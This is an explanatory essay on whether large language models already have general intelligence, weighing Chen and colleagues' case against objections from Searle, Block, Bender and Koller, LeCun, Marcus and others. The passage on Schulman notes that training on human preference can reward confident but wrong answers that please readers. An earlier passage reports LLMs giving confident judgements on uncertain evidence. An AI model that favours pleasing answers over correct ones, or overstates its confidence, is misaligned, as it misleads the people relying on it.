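2. The difference lies in the breadth and depth of their cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within them.
3. We decide whether other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
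4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Judged in this way, LLMs show as much breadth and depth as we ask of any individual person, and often more.
6. The best explanation is that LLMs have general intelligence too.

In Step 1, Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, calling it coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks this step contains the important assumption. He says that Turing had an exact idea of a universal computing machine, but that it isn't clear Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

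Step 2 has no sharp threshold. Clear cases on either side fix the meaning, much as they do for "tall". Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, lists what general intelligence does not require according to the essay. A system can make mistakes, as experts do in their own fields, and it can be ignorant of some subjects, as everyone is. It can work differently from a brain, and it need not surpass people, which would make it superintelligent.

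The evidence for step 5 comes in three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. By this point judges in one experiment had taken GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

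Chen and colleagues said that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, since hardly any human reaches it.

Step 6 is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Suppose a stranger discusses a film with you, finds the error in your tax return and then explains a joke. It is simpler to conclude that the stranger can think than that they had memorised a review, happened to know that one tax rule and had heard the joke before, because the second explanation needs a new assumption for each success. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. Showing that an LLM could have cheated on one exam therefore does little to weaken their case.

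### Things that people have and LLMs seem to lack

Chen and colleagues mostly answer objections that LLMs lack something. The best known is that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. Erika Johnson notes that this objection implies that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. Success on such problems therefore counts against it, at least in that form.

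A related objection is that LLMs have no model of the world behind their words. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system would have one if it could say where a ball would roll if someone tilted the table the other way, and could do the same for countless other cases. Ali Hasan objects on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, and that the essay does not address it. In the thought experiment, a man follows written rules to produce good Chinese replies without knowing any Chinese. Chen and colleagues' reply settles the matter partly by definition, but it has the advantage that experimenters can test for a world model in this sense, whereas there is no agreed test for the further kind of understanding Searle had in mind.

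The authors answer the complaint that LLMs deal only in words by saying that language is people's most powerful tool for "compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, counters that a reader unpacks the compressed text and supplies the knowledge, so a program could produce the text without having any. This is clearly possible for a single paragraph, since a person can brief others on astrophysics without having mastered it. It is harder to believe of a long exchange in which an astrophysicist keeps asking questions without supplying the answers.

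Chen and colleagues regard the idea that general intelligence requires a body as an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story finds the charge of bias puzzling because their essay itself starts from an anthropocentric definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Will Conner says the concern is that general intelligence may depend on acting in an environment and adapting to what happens, and that nobody serious insists on a human body.

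Hawking is a poor example here, since he had walked, handled things and grown up among people before he lost the use of his body. His case shows that someone can keep using intelligence with very little movement, but not that a mind could acquire it without a body. The alien is a better example, provided we don't assume it has a body at the other end of the radio link. LLMs are now the best test of whether a system can learn to reason from recorded material alone, so an argument that such a system needs a body can't assume that LLMs have failed.

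Critics say that LLMs lack agency. The authors accept that LLMs do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents, which can carry out long jobs on their own, usually wait for a user to set the task. The authors compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not required for intelligence. Critics also say that LLMs lack a sense of self, which the authors do not consider necessary either.

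Conner finds the oracle unconvincing. On a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when a situation changes, and pursue them flexibly. An oracle might therefore be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. The answer depends largely on whether the definition counts deciding what to do as a cognitive task. If it does, as seems natural for someone running a business or a laboratory, a pure oracle lacks an important part of human ability. But "almost all" allows some gaps, and most people would still consider an employee generally intelligent if they solved every problem the boss assigned but never proposed one.

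**Poor learning efficiency.** A child can learn a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs enormous amounts of text. The authors reply that a chess player who takes ten years to become a master plays just as well as one who takes a year. Elisa Freschi, on Daily Nous, thinks this reply misses the point. She argues that a baby hears so much less language than an LLM reads that the two are probably doing different things, with the baby recognising a pattern and the LLM relying on quantity.

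The chess comparison works only if intelligence is the skill that someone ends up with. If we learned that one master had needed ten times as many games as the other, we would normally call the quicker one more talented. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites, made a similar distinction in 2019, arguing that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. A better answer is that a trained LLM can often pick up a new concept from one or two examples in a prompt. The slow training might then correspond partly to evolution, which also took a very long time, rather than to childhood alone. That comparison is loose, and it doesn't explain why LLMs need so much text to learn things that evolution can't have taught children, such as the vocabulary of a particular language. Of all the objections,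 the one about how much data LLMs need seems the strongest once the replies are considered.

**False statements.** LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. The industry calls this hallucination. Chen and colleagues say it is becoming less common, and that people too have false memories, biases and illusions. Freschi replies that LLM errors are of a different kind, because they come from picking the wrong statistical association. Another commenter says an LLM's mistakes are hard to predict, while a philosophy professor can usually tell you which subjects they know less well.

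An experiment from 2025 supports the second complaint. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that when people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident ratings even when told that the evidence was uncertain. Those models are now old, and even if newer ones had the same fault, it would mainly be a reason to trust them less. David Duffy makes this point on Daily Nous by comparing LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which people invent memories but can still be generally intelligent.

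Chen and colleagues also object to requirements that come from business, such as perfect reliability, instant learning and profitability. They regard speed and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not part of what it is. They think some of the remaining resistance to calling LLMs generally intelligent comes from the models' "alien" character, because their pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks unlike any person's.

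### The argument from breadth

The earlier essay relies much less on the comparison with people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), compare LLMs with programs such as MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue, which only played chess. Even when engineers trained a program for several tasks at once, they had chosen those tasks in advance. LLMs, they argue, are general in five ways:

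- **Topics:** anything that people have written about online.
- **Tasks:** answering questions, summarising, translating, making decisions and much else.
- **Modalities:** text and images, with sound, video and robot sensors in some systems.
- **Languages:** dozens of them, including pairs for which the training data holds no example translations.
- **Instructability:** learning a new task from the prompt.

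The argument relies most on instructability. A user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, then ask for some. Nobody trained the model to find equiantonyms, but it can try. This extends its range from the tasks in its training data to any task a user can describe. The claim covers only information tasks that people can do, can pose and answer in ordinary language, and can score.

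They also admitted that the LLMs of 2023 invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but did not think these flaws counted against their claim, which was about generality rather than excellence. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer finished in 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but it could run programs with loops and conditions, and people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were vastly better but no more general in that sense.

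Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were wary of treating exam results as evidence of general intelligence, because a person who passes a bar exam probably has many related abilities, while developers may have trained a model narrowly on that type of question. They also warned against confusing fluency with intelligence. They named this mistake after Chauncey Gardiner, a character in *Being There* whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

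They suggest four reasons why people hesitate to accept their conclusion: distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. They call only the first reason healthy, but speculating about motives doesn't answer anyone's argument. Their distinction between two kinds of criticism is more useful. An empirical critic says that a given method won't produce a system that passes a good test, and is proved wrong if one passes. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also have a certain design, such as explicit symbols and rules of logic. The authors reply that if passing the test isn't enough, the critic should improve the test.

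Marcus (2023) answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He put their essay in a line of overconfident claims going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought that computer vision would take a summer to solve. That history is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it bears less on Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who were describing systems that anyone could already try. By January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, treated the question as settled. Like them, he reasoned that engineers trained every earlier landmark system for a particular purpose, while LLMs turned out to be useful for almost anything.

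### Why text prediction might require general intelligence

Agüera y Arcas has since tried to explain why training on text had this effect. In 2015 his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards, and he did not think it would lead to general intelligence. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that "nobody expected" a good next-word predictor to turn out to be a real AI. He changed his mind in 2021, after long conversations with LaMDA, an early Google LLM. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he recalled that LaMDA could write a short working function that was not in its training data, and could tell a joke and explain why it was funny. Such requests have no fixed scoring rule, so engineers could not have trained a separate system for each.

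He is in effect claiming that language is "AGI-complete". The term is modeled on one from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and a method for solving it could be used to solve all the others. People write about everything they think about, so predicting their writing well requires all kinds of knowledge. The next line of a recipe depends on what heat does to eggs, a witness's next answer on what the witness saw and wants to hide, and the next line of a proof on mathematics. Since people can put almost any request into words, a program that could continue every text well could also handle an open-ended set of requests.

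The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, which nobody has built. A real model can score well by predicting the easy words correctly while missing the few that depend on difficult reasoning. So the argument gives us reason to expect a model to gain wider knowledge as its predictions improve, but only tests can show how much it has gained.

Some knowledge is also never written down. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter cites research by law professors who found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that judges' written opinions leave out considerations that often decide appeals. An LLM trained on these opinions would learn how judges explain their decisions better than how they make them. A good enough predictor might still infer some of the unstated reasons from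 the pattern of rulings, as legal scholars try to do.

### From human behaviour to machine behaviour

Both essays infer a general ability from what LLMs do. The most serious objection to this is that an LLM, unlike a stranger, may sound intelligent only because it was trained on so much human writing.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how a system came to exist. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should stop trusting that glance after learning that skilled people have been making imitation apples. Likewise, when another person talks sensibly, we have good reason to think they do it in much the same way as we do, but we don't have good reason to think this of an LLM.

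Maudlin also imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of that behaviour, because such a table could never exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An LLM is tiny by comparison, so it must be using regularities to produce replies that nobody stored. Maudlin responds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being that large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

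Knowing where LLMs come from has a more definite effect on how the evidence adds up. Suppose an LLM passes five tests, in law, mathematics, coding, poetry and small talk, and that a generally intelligent system would be three times as likely as any other to pass each one. If the tests are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and someone who began 20% confident should end at about 98%. But if anything able to pass one test can pass all five, because the same huge body of text prepares it for all of them, the last four passes add nothing and confidence should rise only to about 43%. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates, but it accumulates more slowly for LLMs than it would for a stranger. Solving problems whose answers aren't in existing text is stronger evidence than passing more exams, which is why AI proofs of open mathematical problems matter so much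 to this argument.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same difference in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. Vannacci argues that human minds and LLMs are not comparable black boxes, because scientists do not fully understand how the mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of text. In Vannacci's view, this principle already explains what LLMs do without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

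It is hard to see how anything could meet that condition. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail it too, and we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. "Text prediction" also describes the training task, and it explains little about how a trained network arrives at a particular answer, just as "natural selection favours survival" explains little about how a person does long division. Bergen says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful."

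The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) denies that this is a matter of weighing explanations. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he compares LLMs to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks become, we know they are only simulating magic, because their methods couldn't produce real magic. Feser argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so better engineering only makes the simulation more convincing. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or language is only the usual result of that ability.

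Feser is right that nobody explains what the word "cognitive" adds to the definition. But his comparison with magic assumes what he needs to show. We know what real magic would require and that sleight of hand doesn't supply it. We have no comparable knowledge of how physical processes give rise to concepts, and neurons too respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings. Feser could reply that human understanding is not entirely physical, but then his conclusion would depend on that much larger claim.

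Salvaggio objects more narrowly that developers optimise LLMs to produce convincing language, so treating convincing language as proof of intelligence uses the same standard to build the system and to judge it. This is a strong objection to conversation tests, but it is weaker where results can be checked independently, as with code, which he accepts either runs or doesn't.

### How low the standard is

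Even if the inference is sound, its conclusion might not be very interesting. Chen and colleagues begin by defining general intelligence demandingly, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But Chen sums up the result more cautiously, saying that insofar as individual people have general intelligence, "current LLMs do too". No individual can do most of what humanity can do, so Chen and colleagues make the standard much easier to meet when they allow a machine the same gaps as a person.

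A commenter on Leiter Reports thinks the essay lowers the standard for general intelligence where that suits its argument. It excuses an LLM from matching specialists in every subject because no person could, yet no person has an LLM's memory, data or electricity supply either. The commenter suggests asking how well a human with the same resources would perform, and compares the essay to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, matching its path to a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". Comparing humans and LLMs with equal resources would be a fair test of efficiency, but a system can have an ability without being efficient, as an aeroplane flies despite using far more energy than a bird.

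Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the essay weakens the original meaning of AGI. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An oracle that waits for questions fits this definition poorly. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, accepts that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another, because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities. It mainly objects that the essay shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction robots even when the essay explicitly excludes superintelligence.

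This standard rules out calculators, chess programs and every AI system of the twentieth century, but it may not rule out much that came later. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who agrees with Chen and colleagues, wrote on Leiter Reports in February 2026 that LLMs had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied their own standard to models that still got simple sums wrong. If few later systems are ruled out, knowing that a system is generally intelligent tells you little about whether it could do a particular job or run a research project.

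The claim still matters scientifically. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that he and almost everyone he knew had expected general intelligence to need some special, undiscovered structure, and he now thinks it came mostly from scale. If he is right, a system can become generally intelligent without a body, goals of its own or a childhood. That would overturn several old theories of the mind, but it would also make GPT-6 Astra a late example of AGI and mean that OpenAI's "AGI era" began several years before Brockman announced it.

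## The view that fluent language is not understanding

Chen and colleagues judge a machine by what it says and does. The best-known objections to that method are older than today's chatbots, and come from philosophers who imagined machines that converse perfectly but understand nothing. Other critics, mostly scientists and engineers, argue that training on text leaves out abilities a general intelligence needs. A better chatbot could prove these critics wrong, but some of the philosophers' arguments would still apply whatever it said.

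### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, researchers wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program might correctly answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some people said the program understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined doing the program's job himself.

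He sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese, which he can't read. The rules tell him which shapes to write in response to which other shapes, and they are so good that Chinese readers take his answers for a native speaker's. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain a story and questions about it. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. He later set out the argument in steps:

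1. Programs work by formal rules for handling symbols (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is there to support step 3.

The standard answer is the systems reply, which holds that any understanding of Chinese would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle is only one part of that system, equivalent to a computer's processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese by itself. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

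Defenders of the systems reply think this answer fails too, because the man's ignorance doesn't show what the process he carries out can do. Suppose a clerk works through a chess engine's instructions by hand, without knowing that the symbols stand for chess pieces. He can't play chess, but something in the room is playing it well, and memorising the instructions wouldn't change that. Searle would say that playing well is only behaviour. He compared a program that simulates understanding to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. But a program that simulates arithmetic really does arithmetic, and the thought experiment doesn't show whether understanding is more like arithmetic or rain.

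The story also makes the work look much easier than it is. An LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce one. People have no reliable intuitions about what a process on that scale could understand, so their feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese is weak evidence.

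Searle thought that some machines understand, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought understanding depended on the brain's "causal powers", much as photosynthesis depends on a plant's chemistry. But he couldn't say which powers mattered, so there is no way to check whether a computer has them.

Searle also granted from the start that the room answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker. If general intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, a system could have it and still lack understanding in his sense. Unless AGI requires that kind of understanding, his argument doesn't count against the claim that AGI has arrived.

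### Block's lookup table

The table of replies that Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues is a version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was attacking a Turing-inspired definition of conversational intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block's machine stores every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, which a team of programmers has written out in advance. When the judge types a remark, the machine searches for a conversation that opens with it and sends back the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on. Although it does nothing except search, the machine meets the definition of intelligence. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in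 the conversation belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Some arithmetic shows how large the table would have to be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 500 words, about four minutes of talk, is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁵⁰.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. But if just ten words would make sense at each point, there are still 10⁵⁰⁰ sensible conversations. Even with one conversation stored in each of the observable universe's 10⁸⁰ or so atoms, the table would hold only one in 10⁴²⁰ of them. They would all fit only if the number of words that made sense at each point averaged less than about 1.45, since 1.45⁵⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁰.

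None of this weakens Block's logical point. A definition must cover every possible case, so a single counterexample defeats it, even one that nobody could build. Block said explicitly that his machine only needed to be logically possible. But his point applies to definitions, and Chen and colleagues instead offer an inference to the best explanation.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended Turing's test by arguing that a long enough conversation rules out the lookup table, given the modest assumption that a machine's storage is limited. With ten choices for each word, for example, there are a trillion possible 12-word conversations, so an LLM with a trillion adjustable numbers that stored one conversation in each would run out of room after 12 words.

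There are still many possibilities between a lookup table and a mind. A program could rely on shallow regularities, such as which phrases tend to follow a complaint, and sound sensible for quite a while. Block's conclusion still matters for LLMs because two systems may produce the same words in different ways, and researchers can look inside an LLM to find out how it produces them.

### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

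The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument about language models in particular. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) asks what a system could learn from the form of language alone, that is, from marks or sounds without anything they refer to.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a newly invented catapult for coconuts, the octopus can get by with the sort of praise B used to give. Then a bear attacks, and A, holding some sticks, asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller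 say the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They define understanding as recovering i from e. Because text supplies only e, they conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it processes.

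A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper concerns the costs of large models and the biases in their training data. It also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people can't help treating fluent text as a message from somebody.

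Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that connecting words to objects is only part of meaning, and often not the important part. Many words, such as "unicorn", have a meaning but refer to nothing that exists. They favour conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "debt" means largely means knowing how it relates to lending, promising, owing and paying. Text is full of information about those relations, so a system that learned to predict text well could acquire much of the meaning.

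A critic can object that a system might learn how words relate to one another without connecting them to anything in the world. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could follow definitions from one word to another forever without learning what any of them meant. Similarly, a system could learn from text that most people write with the right hand and that British drivers keep left, and answer every question about left and right, without being able to tell which side of a room was which.

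That is a real gap, but people have similar ones. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), suggest that an LLM's words may refer in the same way, because the LLM also learned them from people who use them to talk about the world.

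*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues, gives formal results on how much form can teach. It studies learners that can ask whether two expressions are equal in value, much as a programmer's test might state that 2 + 3 equals 5. Such a learner can reproduce a language's meanings well enough to work with them if each expression always has the same value. But the task can become impossible, even in principle, when values depend on context, as they do in any natural language. These results support Bender and Koller's view that form can fall short, but not the stronger claim that it teaches no meaning at all.

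The argument also applies less directly to chatbots than it did in 2020. Developers now train many of them on pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code the chatbots write. These are limited forms of contact with the world that the octopus lacked.

### What LeCun and Marcus think text prediction leaves out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds alternatives to LLMs. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that LLMs were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He had set out his preferred design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central part is a world model that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state:

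sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

To plan, the system predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence that best meets its goals. A robot about to move a full cup of coffee could work out that jerking the cup would cause a spill, without having to try it. LeCun wants the model to predict only what matters, such as whether the cup tips over, and to ignore details like the exact pattern of ripples.

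By "world model", Chen and colleagues mean the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. LeCun uses the term for a component that a system uses to choose its actions. An LLM might have a world model in one sense but not the other, so a good answer to a question about a tilting table doesn't settle the disagreement.

LeCun has supported his position by comparing the amount of data that children and LLMs take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two million bytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large LLM amounts to about the same, and would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But much visual data is repetitive, and children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, so the sheer quantity of visual data can't explain the difference.

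LeCun's best-known technical argument is that errors accumulate as an LLM writes. An LLM produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability ε of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back on course, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being correct. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. He concluded that such models could not be made reliable over long answers.

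The calculation is correct, but its assumption that mistakes can't be fixed is wrong for many tasks. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If one line in a million had contained a mistake that nobody could fix, a proof of the original length would have had about a 3 in 100 million chance of being correct. A model can produce work this long because it can notice its errors and go back to fix them, especially when a checker points them out. The formula may still describe work in which mistakes are hard to detect.

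Gary Marcus is more concerned with abstraction. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small neural network trained to copy even binary numbers, which always end in 0. A person shown these examples works out the rule "repeat the number" and copies 1111 as 1111. The network gave 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. It had learned the pattern in its examples but not the rule. Today's LLMs can easily copy a number they have never seen, but Marcus thinks they have the same weakness on a larger scale and become unreliable when a problem differs too much from their training data.

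In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, written for ChatGPT's third anniversary in November 2025, Marcus says that AGI is achievable and that LLMs have their uses, but that LLMs won't get us to AGI. People often misread him as saying that AGI is impossible. He was blunter about LLMs at the Royal Society in London a month before that article, calling them "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect", according to R&D World. The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because it converses. It is named after a 1966 program that kept conversations going largely by turning people's own statements into questions.

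In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman as betting that there is a new architecture to find that would improve on the transformer, the design behind current LLMs, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus takes this as support for his 2022 argument that larger models of the same kind would not be enough, an argument he says Altman ridiculed. But Altman's bet is a smaller concession than the title suggests, since someone can expect a much better design and still think the present one would reach general intelligence more slowly.

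Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, thinks LLMs lack the ability to keep learning from experience. He estimates that they represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed want to build agents that never stop learning, because they argue that the world is far more complex than any system's picture of it and that systems must constantly correct that picture from experience. The main obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which Sutton thinks is "totally curable". If he is right, this limitation may not last long, whatever it implies about current models.

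### Schulman on training for chat

John Schulman, who helped to create ChatGPT, has made a similar-sounding criticism. He co-founded OpenAI and led its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. He is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. In September 2026 he asked why superhuman chat models had not led to AGI. According to the summary in daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, he answered that conversational ability and general intelligence are different, and that scaling up one doesn't automatically produce the other.

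Schulman's point makes sense given how the method works. The people comparing answers reward whatever reads best to them, and a wrong answer can read better than a correct one if it sounds more confident. Training this way makes a model better at pleasing readers, which is only partly the same as being right. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs, rewards something closer to competence.

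The summary's account of Schulman asking why we aren't "anywhere near AGI" makes him sound much more pessimistic than he is. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Schulman estimated in a podcast recorded that same month that AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three to four years. Unlike Marcus, who thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system, Schulman is criticizing what developers were training them to do.

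In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who declare it AGI, and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He blamed weak judgement and models' inability to check their own work well enough, and said the cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Another guest, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, said AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark but still do less well in the real world. He thought this unlikely because models already apply some of what they learn in training to new situations.

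If Schulman's cycle is real, first impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its intelligence. But the month of disappointment may occur simply because users try easy requests first and harder ones later, which would make any system with uneven abilities seem to get worse.

### What a better chatbot could refute

No improvement in performance could refute Searle, because his thought experiment already assumes perfect performance. But people often treat it as a prediction about performance. Guzey, in *Why I believe in AGI (again)*, had wondered whether ChatGPT was "just a Chinese room", but decided in 2025 that it does understand what it reads. A tweet that mocked an OpenAI model for missing the trivial solution to a logic puzzle convinced him when he went back to it. That may be a sensible reason to think better of the model, but it doesn't answer Searle, who would expect the man in the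 room to solve the puzzle too. No new model could refute Block's objection to defining intelligence by behaviour either.

Bender and Koller's argument has two parts, and current chatbots are evidence against only the second. The first is that if meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, a system trained only on language lacks it, however well it performs. The second is that this lack would show in what the system could do. When they tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, its replies were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This may be because the chatbots have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. But that would mean the octopus failed because it had too little text, and the original claim was that no amount would be enough.

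LeCun made a similar prediction in January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast. If you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too, and he believed that no text explained this because it was too obvious to write down. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that about a year later, GPT-4 easily handled such questions. LeCun was wrong about what a model can infer from text that never states it. He also believes that LLMs are a poor basis for a robot that has to act in a real kitchen, and a model's ability to describe a moving table does little to test that.

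Marcus has been more willing than most critics to say what would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029, several of which reappear among the ten tasks he later drew up with Brundage. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof was new, so it doesn't strictly meet that description, but a system that can write and shorten millions of lines of checkable mathematics looks close to being able to do this. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Marcus's prediction about that looks much more likely to hold.

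Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) also argues that recent models improved partly by using tools such as code interpreters, which follow explicit rules. He has recommended combining neural networks with such rules for decades, so he counts these results as support for his view. By this argument, Lean deserves some of the credit for the Riemann proof. This is a fair point about how the systems work, and it means the proof does not refute his claim that an LLM alone would not be enough. It gives much less support to the view that today's chatbots are far from general intelligence, because the chatbots people use include these tools.

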